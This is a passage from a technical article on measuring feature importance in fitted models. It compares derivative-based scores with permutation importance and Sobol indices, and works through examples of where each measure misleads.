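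The mean signed derivative can provide the missing evidence because, for a normal input, it gives a lower limit on the variance involving the input. This limit is σ² times the square of the mean signed derivative. A mean signed derivative far from zero means that the predictions have an overall trend in the input, and that trend alone produces this much variance. In the table above, the mean signed derivatives are 3 and 2, so the variances are at least 9 and 4. The upper limits are 10 and 5, which are also the exact values. Kucherenko and Iooss give a weaker lower limit when the input's mean isn't zero, but subtracting the mean first gives the stronger limit without changing the slopes or the predictions.

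The inequality also requires predictions without jumps. *LUCID* (2026) gives an example with three independent inputs and a model that returns x1 if x3 is positive and x2 otherwise. All three inputs have a permutation importance of 1, but the slope in x3 is zero wherever it exists.

### Absolute slopes instead of squared ones

The mean absolute derivative alone does not bound the variance, because it can be small even when a few slopes are very steep. Suppose x1 is standard normal and another input determines the model's slope in x1, which is 100 in one case out of 10,000 and zero in the rest. The mean absolute derivative is 0.01, but the mean squared derivative and the variance involving x1 are both 1. A model with a slope of 0.01 everywhere has the same mean absolute derivative, but its variance is 0.0001.

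Knowing the steepest possible slope solves this. If no slope is larger than L in size, each squared slope is at most L times the absolute slope, so

variance involving the input ≤ Poincaré constant × L × mean absolute derivative.

In the example, L is 100 and the limit is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is the exact variance. The largest slope in an analyst's table may be too small to use as L, because the sample may have missed steeper ones. In this example, a sample of 1,000 data points has a 90% chance of missing the steep case.

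The mean absolute derivative gives its own guarantee if the analyst measures changes in the prediction in absolute rather than squared terms. For an input distributed uniformly over a range of width w, the mean absolute difference between the predictions at two randomly drawn values is at most w / 2 times the mean absolute derivative, however steep the slopes are. This is because the slope at any point contributes to the difference only if the two values lie on opposite sides of that point, which happens at most half of the time. If floor areas are uniform between 30 and 120 square metres and the slope is a constant 12 euros per square metre, the limit is 45 × 12 = 540 euros, while the actual average is 360.

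When a prediction changes, its absolute error can't grow by more than the size of that change. The 540 euros is therefore also an upper limit on permutation importance under absolute error, even if the model is wrong. The limit still requires independent inputs, and like the mean squared derivative, it can only show that an input is unimportant.

### Why permutation scores look more unequal

In a linear model, changing one input changes the prediction by the coefficient times that change. The mean squared change in the prediction after shuffling the input is therefore twice the squared coefficient times the input's variance, which is twice the square of the spread-scaled score. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives the same result for permutation importance on validation data, assuming that the fitted coefficients equal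 the true ones.

Two inputs with spread-scaled scores of 2 and 1 thus have permutation importances of 8 and 2. The ranking is the same, but the ratio rises from 2:1 to 4:1, and the first input's share of the total rises from 67% to 80%. Someone comparing bar charts of the two measures could see conflicting evidence about how dominant the first input is, although the values in one chart are simply proportional to the squares of the values in the other.

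Halving the permutation importance and taking the square root makes the scores comparable. For the three flats, half of 76,800 is 38,400, and its square root is 196 euros. This equals the slope, 12 euros per square metre, multiplied by the standard deviation of the floor areas, 16.3 square metres.

Losses of R² are also on a squared scale, because they are increases in mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes. In the diabetes example from the scikit-learn manual, shuffling s5 lowered R² by 0.204 and shuffling blood pressure lowered it by 0.088, a ratio of 2.3. If the model's coefficients are right, the ratio of the spread-scaled scores is only about 1.5.

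### A test on the g-function

Researchers in sensitivity analysis often test their methods on the g-function, which multiplies one V-shaped factor per input. Each factor is (|4x − 2| + a) / (1 + a), with x uniform between 0 and 1, and a larger constant a makes the factor flatter. Kucherenko and Iooss used eight independent inputs. Their Sobol indices and limits are below, together with the mean absolute derivatives, which equal 4 / (1 + a):

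| Input | a | Mean absolute derivative | Total Sobol index | Limit from the mean squared derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 4 | 0.788 | 3.828 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 0.242 | 1.178 |
| x3 | 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.0343 | 0.167 |
| x4 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.0105 | 0.0509 |
| x5 to x8 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.000105 | 0.00051 |

All three measures rank the inputs in the same order. A Sobol index can't exceed 1, so the upper limits of 3.828 for x1 and 1.178 for x2 are uninformative. With a cut-off of 5%, the limits correctly show that x5 to x8 are unimportant, but they are too high to show the same for x3 and x4, whose true indices are 3.4% and 1.0%.

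Each limit is about 4.9 times too high, because a V is equally steep on both sides but ends at the height where it started. The rankings agree because this factor is the same for every input. If some inputs had V-shaped and others straight-line effects, the limits could rank them in the wrong order. Kucherenko and Iooss accept that the two rankings can be very different for highly nonlinear models. They expect similar rankings only for linear or nearly linear models, although they note that product functions like this one can also give similar rankings.

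Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2025), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, write that derivative-based measures can't be used to rank inputs at all. This is too strong, because the ranking is exact for linear models once the analyst scales each slope by its input's spread. The advice is reasonable for a nonlinear model if the aim is to rank inputs by their share of the variance.

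The limits matter most when the model is slow to run. Lambert and colleagues consider simulations in which a single run can take dozens of hours. Most fitted regression models predict thousands of cases in a second, so an analyst can shuffle each input and measure how much the predictions change. One shuffle per input takes no more predictions than finite differences do, so the analyst has little reason to infer from slopes how much such a model's predictions rely on each input.

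### Weighted inequalities

Recent work tightens the limits by weighting slopes by where they occur. For an input that is uniform between 0 and 1, a common choice is to multiply each squared slope by x(1 − x) / 2 before averaging. This weight is largest in the middle, where a rise in the prediction separates two large groups of data points. An equally steep rise near one end separates only a few points from the rest, so it adds less variance. In Kucherenko and Iooss's g-function test, this version lowers the limit for x4 from 0.0509 to 0.0418, which is below the 5% cut-off.

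Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, study how to choose the weights. The inequality is exact for one shape of function, which depends on the weight, so they estimate the shape of each input's effect and build the weight to match. One of their test functions is x1 + x2² + x3³ + x4⁴ + x5⁵, with all inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Working out the limits for two of the inputs gives:

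| | x1 | x5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary limit | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Limit with weight x(1 − x) / 2 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Limit with a weight matched to the effect | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The ordinary limit is much too high for x5 because the fifth power is nearly flat over most of the range and very steep close to 1. The mean absolute derivative is 1 for all five inputs because each term rises from 0 to 1. In simulations with samples of 150 points, Heredia and colleagues found that the matched weights gave the most accurate limits and the ordinary inequality gave the least accurate.

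They also tested a simplified flood model with eight inputs. The weighted limits were tight for three of the four most influential inputs but poor for the fourth, the dyke's height. The cost of maintaining the dyke first falls and then rises with its height, and their method of matching weights comes with a guarantee only when the effect goes in one direction.

Weights also help with heavy-tailed inputs, which have no ordinary Poincaré constant. Another remedy is to change the input's scale, for example by taking its logarithm. This does not change the variance involving that input, so a limit that holds in log units also holds for the model in raw units. If the logarithm of income is normal, the constant in log units is the variance of log income.

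A poor choice of input scale can make the derivative-based upper bound on a Sobol index useless. Roustant and colleagues take f = x1 + x2 with two independent standard normal inputs. In the original units, the bound for each input is 0.5, which equals its Sobol index. Converting each input to its rank makes the mean squared derivative infinite, because the slope in rank units grows without limit in the tails.

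The inequalities above require the inputs to be independent of each other. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) relaxes this to independence between blocks of inputs. In the flood model, river flow and riverbed roughness can then be correlated, as long as they are independent of the remaining inputs. When Heredia modelled the correlations with a normal-type dependence, the weighted limits were lower than the ordinary ones for every block and both outputs. The method gives one limit for flow and roughness together, so it can't rank one above the other.

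### Noise inputs in an overfitted model

The derivation linking permutation importance to slopes assumes that the model is exactly right, which fitted models rarely are. For example, suppose the outcome doesn't depend on x2, a standard normal input that is independent of everything else, and we fit a linear regression to 16 data points whose outcomes include noise with standard deviation 2. In such a small sample, x2 will be somewhat correlated with the noise by chance, so its coefficient will typically be about 2 / √16 = 0.5 in size.

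If the coefficient is 0.5, the mean absolute derivative is also 0.5. Shuffling x2 changes the predictions by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 in mean square. But on held-out data, the expected permutation importance is zero, because the original and shuffled values of x2 are equally unrelated to the outcome. This holds for any model and any measure of error, although a single shuffle will give a value slightly above or below zero.

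On the training data, permutation importance would be about 0.5 instead of zero, because the coefficient was fitted to a chance correlation in those data. Held-out data are therefore needed to find inputs that the model has overfitted.

More generally, let the true coefficient of an independent input with variance 1 be β, and let the fitted coefficient be b. Its prediction reliance is 2 × b², while its expected permutation importance on held-out data is 2 × b × β:

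| True coefficient | Fitted coefficient | Mean absolute derivative | Prediction reliance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The second row shows the ridge regression from the section on scaling, where the penalty halved a coefficient of 3. Permutation importance is twice the prediction reliance because the model responds too weakly to an important input. In the last row, the coefficient has the wrong sign, so shuffling the input improves the predictions.

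*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* defends its assumption of exact coefficients on the grounds that errors in them inflate the loss both before and after the shuffle. However, such errors can lower the loss after the shuffle. In the second row of the table, leaving aside the noise in the outcomes, the wrong coefficient raises the mean squared error before the shuffle from 0 to 2.25 but lowers it after the shuffle from 18 to 11.25, so the difference between the two falls from 18 to 9.

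Both scores for the noise input are correct. The derivative score shows that the model's predictions rely on x2, and permutation importance shows that its accuracy doesn't. A bank checking whether its credit model responds to an irrelevant detail of an application should use the slope or the prediction reliance, because such a response affects applicants even when it doesn't change average accuracy. Someone deciding which inputs are worth collecting should use permutation importance.

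The same shuffle of an input gives both its permutation importance and the mean squared change in the predictions, so comparing them takes no extra predictions. The model probably responds too strongly to the input if permutation importance on held-out data is far below the mean squared change, and too weakly if it is far above.

### Faults of permutation importance

Permutation importance depends on how the analyst measures error. Suppose a model predicts rents exactly. A balcony adds 20 euros a month and half of the flats have one, while a private pool adds 200 euros and 1% of the flats have one. The two features are independent. The last row of the table adds random noise with a standard deviation of 100 euros to the actual rents:

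| Permutation importance | Balcony | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 200 | 792 |
| Absolute error | 10 | 4.0 |
| Absolute error, noisy rents | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The pool ranks first under squared error, which gives more weight to rare, large changes. The balcony ranks first under absolute error, but only if the rents contain little noise. With more noise, a change of 20 euros moves some predictions closer to the actual rent and others further away, and these effects largely cancel. Under squared error, the noise has no effect on the average change in error.

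Some authors report a ratio instead of a difference. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) divides the root mean squared error after the shuffle by the root mean squared error before it. This ratio depends on how noisy the outcomes are. If shuffling raises the mean squared error by 4, the ratio is 2.24 when the original mean squared error is 1 but only 1.12 when it is 16. Using the ratio instead of the difference doesn't change how inputs rank within one model, but it can change comparisons between models.

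Bénard and colleagues found three different definitions of permutation importance for random forests in popular software. Scikit-learn shuffles inputs in a separate test set and measures the error of the whole forest. Other packages shuffle inputs in the data points that each tree didn't see during training, and measure the error of either single trees or the forest. People use the three versions interchangeably, but Bénard and colleagues prove that they approach different values as the sample grows. One package also divides the score by its standard deviation, so an irrelevant input can get a high score when that standard deviation is close to zero.

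The most serious fault of permutation importance is that shuffling creates combinations of inputs that don't occur, such as days whose lowest temperature is above their highest, and the data don't constrain the model's predictions for them.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let f = x1 − x2, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The inputs mostly move together, so the variance of the predictions is only 0.2. Shuffling x1 breaks the correlation and gives a permutation importance of 2. Half of that, 1, is five times the variance of the predictions. With independent inputs and a correct model, half of the permutation importance cannot exceed that variance, so a value this high is a sign that the shuffle has taken the model outside its data.

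*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) describes the same problem for two nearly redundant inputs, where shuffling one produces unusual pairs of values and a large rise in error. In *Covered Information Disentanglement* (2021), Pereira, Stroes and colleagues argue, conversely, that permutation importance undervalues correlated inputs, because when one is shuffled the other still supplies part of its information. Scores can be inflated when a model subtracts one correlated input from the other, and low when it spreads its weight evenly over several of them. The derivative score avoids impossible combinations because it is computed at real data points, but the slope there may still describe a direction in which the data hardly vary.

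One remedy is to draw the replacement values from cases with similar values of the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) argues for restricting shuffles and notes that unrestricted shuffling gives the total Sobol index only when the inputs are independent. Restricted replacement keeps the combinations realistic, but it measures what an input adds once the others are known. In an example from *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, two inputs each have a total Sobol index of 0.5 when they are independent and 0 when they are perfectly correlated. Both inputs can therefore score zero even when the model depends heavily on them.

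## Function shapes that mislead the average

A slope describes how a model's prediction changes very close to one data point. It indicates the effect of a larger change only if the prediction keeps moving in the same direction at about the same rate. For four function shapes, slopes misrepresent the effect of larger changes, even when the inputs are independent and the fitted model is the true regression function. In the examples below, outcomes follow the model, so permutation importance under squared error equals the mean squared change in the predictions.

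### Ripples

Take f = x1 + 0.05 × sin(40π × x2), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. As x2 goes from 0 to 1 with x1 fixed, the prediction goes through 20 waves but never moves more than 0.05 from its middle value.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 1 | 4 |
| Permutation importance | 0.167 | 0.0025 |
| Share of the variance | 98.5% | 1.5% |

For a uniform input with a range of 1, the mean absolute derivative equals the prediction's total variation, so 20 waves that each rise and fall by 0.1 give a score of 4. Permutation importance depends only on how far apart the predictions are before and after shuffling, so 40 waves of the same height would double the derivative score to 8 but leave permutation importance unchanged. Multiplying the derivative score by the input's standard deviation doesn't help, because both inputs have the same standard deviation.

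The score of 4 is still correct as a measure of sensitivity. Changing x2 by 0.01 changes the prediction by 0.037 on average, compared with only 0.01 for the same change in x1. If an instrument measures both inputs with errors of about that size, x2 is the one to measure more precisely. The score misleads only when someone reads it as the reason predictions differ between cases.

Flexible models can fit ripples caused by noise in their training data, and this may barely reduce their accuracy. In *BooST*, Fonseca, Medeiros and colleagues (2018) compared four methods on simulated data with known slopes. On one of their two test functions, with 1,000 training points, a neural network's prediction error was 17% larger than the best method's, but its slope error was more than three times as large. They also found that overfitting harms the slopes more than the predictions.

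### Noisy functions and global activity scores

In *Global Activity Scores*, Yue and Ökten (2025) tested how noise affects several importance measures. Their first test function is f(z) = z1 + 2z2 + … + 10z10 + 10(z1z2 − z9z10), where all ten inputs are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. They added random noise with standard deviation k every time they evaluated the function. Without noise, the function's standard deviation is about 5.8, so a k of 0.1 is less than 2% of that.

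They estimated mean squared derivatives at 20,000 points, using finite differences with a step of 0.001. Their own measure, the full global activity score, uses two independently drawn values of an input. It divides the change in the function by the distance between the two values, squares the result and averages. They compared both with total Sobol indices:

| Noise k | Mean squared derivative | Global activity score |
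|---|---|---|
| 0 | same ranking as Sobol | same ranking as Sobol |
| 0.01 | most ranks right, relative sizes wrong | almost identical to Sobol |
| 0.1 | fails to find the important inputs | ranking right except for inputs 1 and 6 |
| 1 | fails to find the important inputs | too high for the least important inputs |

The failure occurs because dividing by a step of 0.001 multiplies the noise by 1,000, which adds 2k² / 0.001² to every mean squared derivative. Without noise, these values range from 9 to 108. With k = 0.01, the noise adds 200 to each, so z10's share of the total falls from 26% to 13%. With k = 0.1, it adds 20,000, and the standard error of each score is about 200, which is more than the gap between the most and least important inputs. Averaging absolute derivatives instead of squared ones doesn't solve the problem. The true mean absolute derivatives are at most 10, while with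 k = 0.1 noise alone would give every input a score of about 113.

A fitted model normally returns the same prediction for the same input, so its predictions contain no random noise. But ripples in the fitted function that are shorter than the finite-difference step have the same effect as noise, because they make neighbouring predictions differ in ways unrelated to the overall trend. Backpropagation avoids the error from the step but still returns the ripples' steep slopes.

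These experiments support wide steps more than global activity scores in particular. Yue and Ökten also tried Morris's elementary effects with absolute values, and found them at least as robust to noise, with a ranking consistent with the Sobol indices. With Morris's usual step of two thirds of the range, even k = 1 produces false slopes of only about 1.7 on average. Global activity scores use random distances, some of them very short, so they still magnify part of the noise. They also save little computation, since they took 202,000 function evaluations in this test, compared with 220,000 for the total Sobol indices used as the benchmark.

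### Saturation

A prediction saturates when further changes in the input have almost no effect on it. The curve f = tanh(10x) rises from −1 to 1, almost entirely between x = −0.3 and x = 0.3. Suppose x is either −1 or +1, with equal probability. The slope is then about 0.00000008 at every data point, so the score is practically zero. But shuffling x gives half of the points the opposite value, which changes their predictions by 2. The mean squared change is therefore half of 4, or 2.

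Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a similar example with a single ReLU unit: f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The prediction rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so it gives x no credit, even though the prediction is 1 there and 0 at x = 0. This violates their proposed requirement that an explanation of a prediction give an input some credit whenever changing that input alone from a reference value changes the prediction.

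Saturation also occurs in trained networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, gradually brightened 30 random photographs from black to their normal intensity and recorded an image classifier's score for the label it chose. The score levelled off for every photograph, usually at about 20% of full brightness. For a photograph of a camera, the steepest slopes were mostly at pixels to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score for "reflex camera" from 0.994 to 0.997. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that slopes flatten only after the network has learned a feature well, so an accurate model can still saturate.

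Those examples concern single predictions, and averaging over many data points partly corrects the problem. If x is uniform between 0 and 2 in the ReLU example, half of the points have a slope of 1, so the score is 0.5. Multiplying the score by the range of 2 gives the full rise of 1. The average fails when few data points lie where the prediction changes. If 98% of the points in the tanh example are at −1 or +1 and the rest are spread evenly between them, the score is only 0.02.

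### Steps and tree models

Let f be 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above, with x uniform between 0 and 1. The slope is zero at every sampled point, so the derivative score is zero. Shuffling x moves half the points across the step and changes each of their predictions by 1, so permutation importance is 0.5.

A decision tree's predictions consist entirely of such steps, because the tree compares inputs with thresholds and gives the same prediction to all cases in the same final group, or leaf. Random forests average many trees, and boosted trees add them up, so their predictions also change only in jumps. The mean absolute derivative is therefore zero for every input of these models, however much the predictions depend on that input.

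Finite differences with a small step don't reliably fix this. For the single step above and 1,000 data points, the expected results are:

| Size of the finite difference | Points that cross the jump | Slope at those points | Average slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |

The expected average is the same in each row, but with the smallest difference there is a 37% chance that no point crosses the jump, in which case the score is zero.

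### Rare steep regions

A very steep but continuous rise causes nearly the same trouble as a jump. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and f rises from 0 to 1 over a stretch 0.001 wide in the middle. The slope is 1,000 there and zero elsewhere, so the true mean absolute derivative is 1. With 100 data points, there is a 90% chance that none falls in the steep stretch. The score is then 0, and so is its standard error, because all the sampled slopes are equal. If one point falls there, the score is 10. Permutation importance is about 0.5, and 100 points are enough to estimate it well because nearly every point is on one side of the rise or the other.

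A small part of the data can also dominate the average when the function is less extreme. Yue and Ökten reuse an example by Sobol' and Kucherenko with four inputs, all uniform between 0 and 1. The function is the sum of the inputs, each minus 0.5, plus 50 × (x1 − 0.5) × (x2 − 0.5)⁵. The last term is almost flat in x2 near the middle of x2's range and steep near the ends.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4 |
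|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Mean squared derivative | 1.22 | 3.26 | 1 |

The inputs x1 and x2 contribute equally to the variance, but both derivative scores rank x2 first, and squaring the derivatives widens the gap. The global activity scores also rank x2 above x1, but by a smaller margin.

Yue and Ökten also tested the measures on a standard model of a power grid. The output is the voltage at one node, and the inputs are the power at each of 14 nodes, with standard deviations equal to half of their means. Node 4 had the second-largest total Sobol index, 0.22, but its share of the summed mean squared derivatives was at most 0.00003. Yue and Ökten attribute the disagreement to the large variance of the inputs. But the variance bound for normal inputs implies that an input with a Sobol index of 0.22 can't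 have a mean squared derivative near zero, so its share can be this small only if other inputs have enormous ones. The nodes' spreads don't differ enough to explain this. A few extreme slopes probably dominated the total, which would make the inputs without them look irrelevant in a chart of percentages.

### Wider steps

Each remedy for these problems works for some of the shapes and requires a new choice from the analyst:

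| Remedy | Ripples | Saturation | Steps | Rare steep regions | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide finite steps | yes | if the step is long enough | yes | yes | step length |
| Averaging nearby slopes | yes | only with wide noise | no | partly | width of the noise |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes, with a suitable baseline | no | with enough points on the path | baseline |
| Smooth substitute for a tree model | no | no | yes | no | amount of smoothing |

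The simplest remedy is to move each input by a substantial amount and average the absolute change in the prediction. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) recommends such steps instead of derivatives for all nonlinear models. The paper keeps the signs of the changes, but ranking features requires absolute values, as it does with derivatives.

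In the ripple example, changing a feature by one standard deviation (0.29) changes the prediction by 0.29 for x1 and by about 0.04 for x2, which correctly ranks x1 above x2. For the unit step function, the average change is also 0.29, because 29% of the points cross the jump.

The result depends on the step's length. The change for x2 varies between 0 and about 0.064, depending on where in a wave the step ends. A step of exactly 0.25 gives 0 because it covers five whole waves. In the tanh example, an upward step of one standard deviation, which is 1, takes x from −1 to 0, where there are no data, or from +1 to 2, where the prediction doesn't change. The average change is 0.5, but a step of 2 towards the other group of points changes the prediction by 2.

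Scholbeck and colleagues suggest choosing a step size that suits the question, such as one kilogram of body weight, or basing it on a measure of spread. In one example, they trained a random forest on an input between −5 and 5, with outcomes equal to the input's square plus noise, then increased each input value by 1. This moved every value above 4 outside the training range, where the measured effects became irregular. They advise shortening steps that leave the training range.

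Rauniyar (2025), in *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests*, uses much shorter steps. The method estimates a random forest's slopes by finite differences, computes their average gradient outer product, transforms the inputs with that matrix and trains a new forest on the result. The step for each input is 0.1 times a robust estimate of its standard deviation, based on the median distance from the median. Halving the step lowered Cohen's kappa, the accuracy measure, by 0.009, and doubling it lowered kappa by 0.013. Omitting the transformation lowered it by 0.036, so a poor step length could lose about a third of the benefit. Finite differences can therefore extract useful slopes from a forest, but these results don't test whether the slopes rank single inputs correctly. The robust estimate, and so the step, is also zero for any input with the same value in more than half of the cases.

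Prediction reliance is the average change in the prediction when an analyst moves each input to values that other cases in the data have. It handles all four shapes without a step length, but it no longer measures sensitivity to small changes, and the moves can still produce impossible combinations of values when inputs are correlated.

### Averaging over nearby points

Another approach keeps the slopes but averages them over a small neighbourhood. *SmoothGrad* (2017) does this for image classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of an image and averaging their slopes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) explains that if the derivative fluctuates sharply over short distances, its value at one point means less than its average nearby. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image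 Classification* (2021), the method's developers used noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

To remove ripples, an analyst has to average the signed slopes around each data point before taking absolute values. In the ripple example, averaging over input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers the score for x2 from 4 to 1.8, and a standard deviation of 0.02 lowers it to 0.17, while the score for x1 stays at 1. Taking absolute values first would leave the score for x2 at about 4 regardless of the noise level.

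Smoothing a saturated function requires wider noise. In the tanh example, x has a range of 2, so the recommended noise is 0.2 to 0.4. The smoothed slope is about 0.0002 with noise of 0.2 and about 0.1 with noise of 0.4, because only the wider noise often reaches the rising part of the curve. For a rare steep region, the noisy copies act as extra data points. With 50 copies of each of 100 points, about five copies would fall in the stretch of width 0.001, so the score would seldom be zero but would still vary a lot.

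Averaging slopes over noisy copies of an input doesn't help with tree models, because the slope is zero at those copies too. The analyst has to average the predictions over the noise first and then measure how that average changes as the input moves. For a smooth function, either order gives the same result.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares each data point with a reference point called the baseline. It averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the data point:

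attribution of an input = (its value − its baseline value) × average slope in that input along the line.

For a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, the attributions of all inputs add up exactly to the prediction at the data point minus the prediction at the baseline. To rank the inputs, an analyst can average the absolute attributions over the data. In the tanh example with a baseline of 0, the attributions are 1 and −1, so the average is 1 instead of nearly zero. In the ripple example with both baselines at 0.5, x1 gets 0.25 and x2 gets 0.03, because the rises and falls cancel along the line.

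The method requires enough points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 usually bring the result within 5%, but 20 can be too few when the function has ripples. On the way from x2 = 0 to x2 = 1, 20 evenly spaced points all land where the wave is steepest, and x2 gets an attribution of 6.28 instead of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference in predictions, which would reveal this error. With a tree model, the slopes are zero all along the line, so the attributions are zero too. They aren't guaranteed to add up to the difference in predictions, because the predictions jump.

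A baseline is hard to choose in regression. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using an input with no signal and a prediction near zero, such as a black image, but a flat with no floor area and no ceiling height makes little sense. With that baseline, a 2.5-metre ceiling accounts for 200 euros of the predicted rent in the linear model from the beginning, although ceilings in the data range only from 2.4 to 2.6 metres. With a baseline of 2.5 metres, ceiling height adds or subtracts at most 8 euros for any flat in the data.

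The straight line from the baseline to the data point is also a choice. Suppose f is the smaller of x1 and x2, the baseline is 0 for both, and the data point has x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change in the prediction to x1, while a Shapley method that changes one input at a time and averages over both orders attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of conditions that uniquely identify the method.

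### Smooth substitutes for tree models

For tree models, an analyst can also replace the jumps with smooth curves, which gives the slopes an exact formula. Fonseca and colleagues do this in BooST, a version of boosted trees in which a case belongs partly to both sides of each split. The weight on one side follows a logistic curve, and a parameter γ sets its steepness. A large γ makes the split almost a jump, and a small γ makes it almost a straight line.

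In the comparison mentioned earlier, with 1,000 training points, the errors on new data were:

| | Error in predictions | Error in slopes |
|---|---|---|
| BooST | 0.144 | 0.107 |
| Neural network | 0.168 | 0.352 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.167 | 0.363 |
| Random forest | 0.187 | 0.437 |

The slopes for ordinary boosted trees and random forests came from finite differences. The true function was smooth, which favours BooST, so the gap might be smaller if the true function had jumps.

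The user now has to choose γ, and a good fit to the training data is a poor guide. In another simulation, values between 10 and 100 gave by far the smallest training error but very poor slope estimates. Fonseca and colleagues mostly drew γ at random between 0.5 and 5, dividing it by the input's standard deviation when inputs had different scales. For a unit step at the midpoint of a uniformly distributed input's range, those values of γ give scores from 0.41 to 1.00 if the predictions on either side stay fixed. Refitting those predictions would partly offset the difference.

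BooST is also a different model from the forest or boosted trees that an analyst may want to explain. The analyst can use it as a surrogate by training it on the existing model's predictions instead of the outcomes, but even a surrogate that closely reproduces those predictions can have different slopes. Its scores are therefore better evidence about the existing model when they agree with how much that model's predictions change over wide steps in each feature.

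Another option is to start with a model that has smooth parts. xRFM, a method by Beaglehole and colleagues, splits the data into leaves and fits a kernel model, which can vary continuously, within each one. It had the lowest error in a comparison with 31 other methods on 100 regression data sets, so a model with usable slopes need not be less accurate. However, those slopes only describe changes within a leaf. The models on either side of a split can give different predictions at the boundary, and the derivative score leaves out that jump.

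## Correlated inputs and slopes the data do not determine

When two inputs always move together, the data do not show the effect of changing one while the other stays fixed. The fitted model still has a partial derivative with respect to each input, but its value may come from the training method rather than from the data.

### Duplicate inputs

Suppose that x2 is an exact copy of a standard normal input x1, and that the outcome equals x1. The model f = a × x1 + (1 − a) × x2 then predicts every outcome perfectly, whatever the number a is:

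| a | Mean absolute derivatives of x1 and x2 | Permutation importances of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 10 | 10 and 9 | 200 and 162 |

This freedom also affects how unrelated inputs rank. If the model has a third, independent input with a slope of 0.8, that input ranks first when a is 0.5, second when a is 1 and last when a is 10. Its slope and the predictions are the same in all three models.

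Permutation importance has the same problem. Shuffling x1 alone separates it from its copy, and the size of the resulting error depends on a. Because the errors are squared, the scores differ even more between models than the slopes do.

The data determine the effect of moving both inputs together. Raising x1 and x2 by the same amount raises the prediction by a + (1 − a) = 1 times that amount in every model. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by the same amount changes the prediction by 2a − 1 times that amount, which is 0, 1 or 19 in the three models, and the data do not determine which value is right.

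Each score still describes its own model correctly. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers in the same tank. If the first thermometer drifts by 0.1 degrees, the prediction moves by 0.05 in the model with a = 0.5 and by 1 in the model with a = 10. An engineer who uses the model with a = 10 needs to know about this sensitivity. But the score does not show that temperature has an effect of 10, or that other accurate models must have a similar slope.

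### A correlation of 0.99

Exact copies are rare, but strong correlations cause a milder form of the same problem. In a least-squares regression with two inputs, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by 1 / (1 − r²), the variance inflation factor. When r is 0.99, the factor is about 50, so the standard error is about seven times as large as with uncorrelated inputs.

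In a linear regression with 100 data points, two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.99, true coefficients of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.71 and a 24% chance of being negative. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.10. The sum of the coefficients still has a standard error of 0.10, but their difference has one of 1.41. A fit with coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5 would therefore not be unusual. Its mean squared error on new data is only 2% higher than the true model's, because the two models' predictions differ by x1 − x2, which has a variance of 0.02.

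Taking absolute values adds an upward bias. Over many such data sets, the signed coefficient averages 0.5, but its absolute value averages 0.70. A linear model has the same slope at every data point, so the standard error computed from the table of slopes is zero however poorly the data determine the coefficient.

### Data near a lower-dimensional surface

A table of pairwise correlations may not reveal the problem. If x1 and x2 are independent with equal variances and x3 = x1 + x2, no correlation exceeds 0.71, yet any two of the inputs determine the third. The data lie on a plane, so they determine slopes along the plane but not across it.

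On a curved surface, even the variance inflation factor can fail. Suppose that the points (x1, x2) are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The inputs are uncorrelated, so both variance inflation factors are 1. Now compare f = x1 with

f = x1 + 5 × (x1² + x2² − 1).

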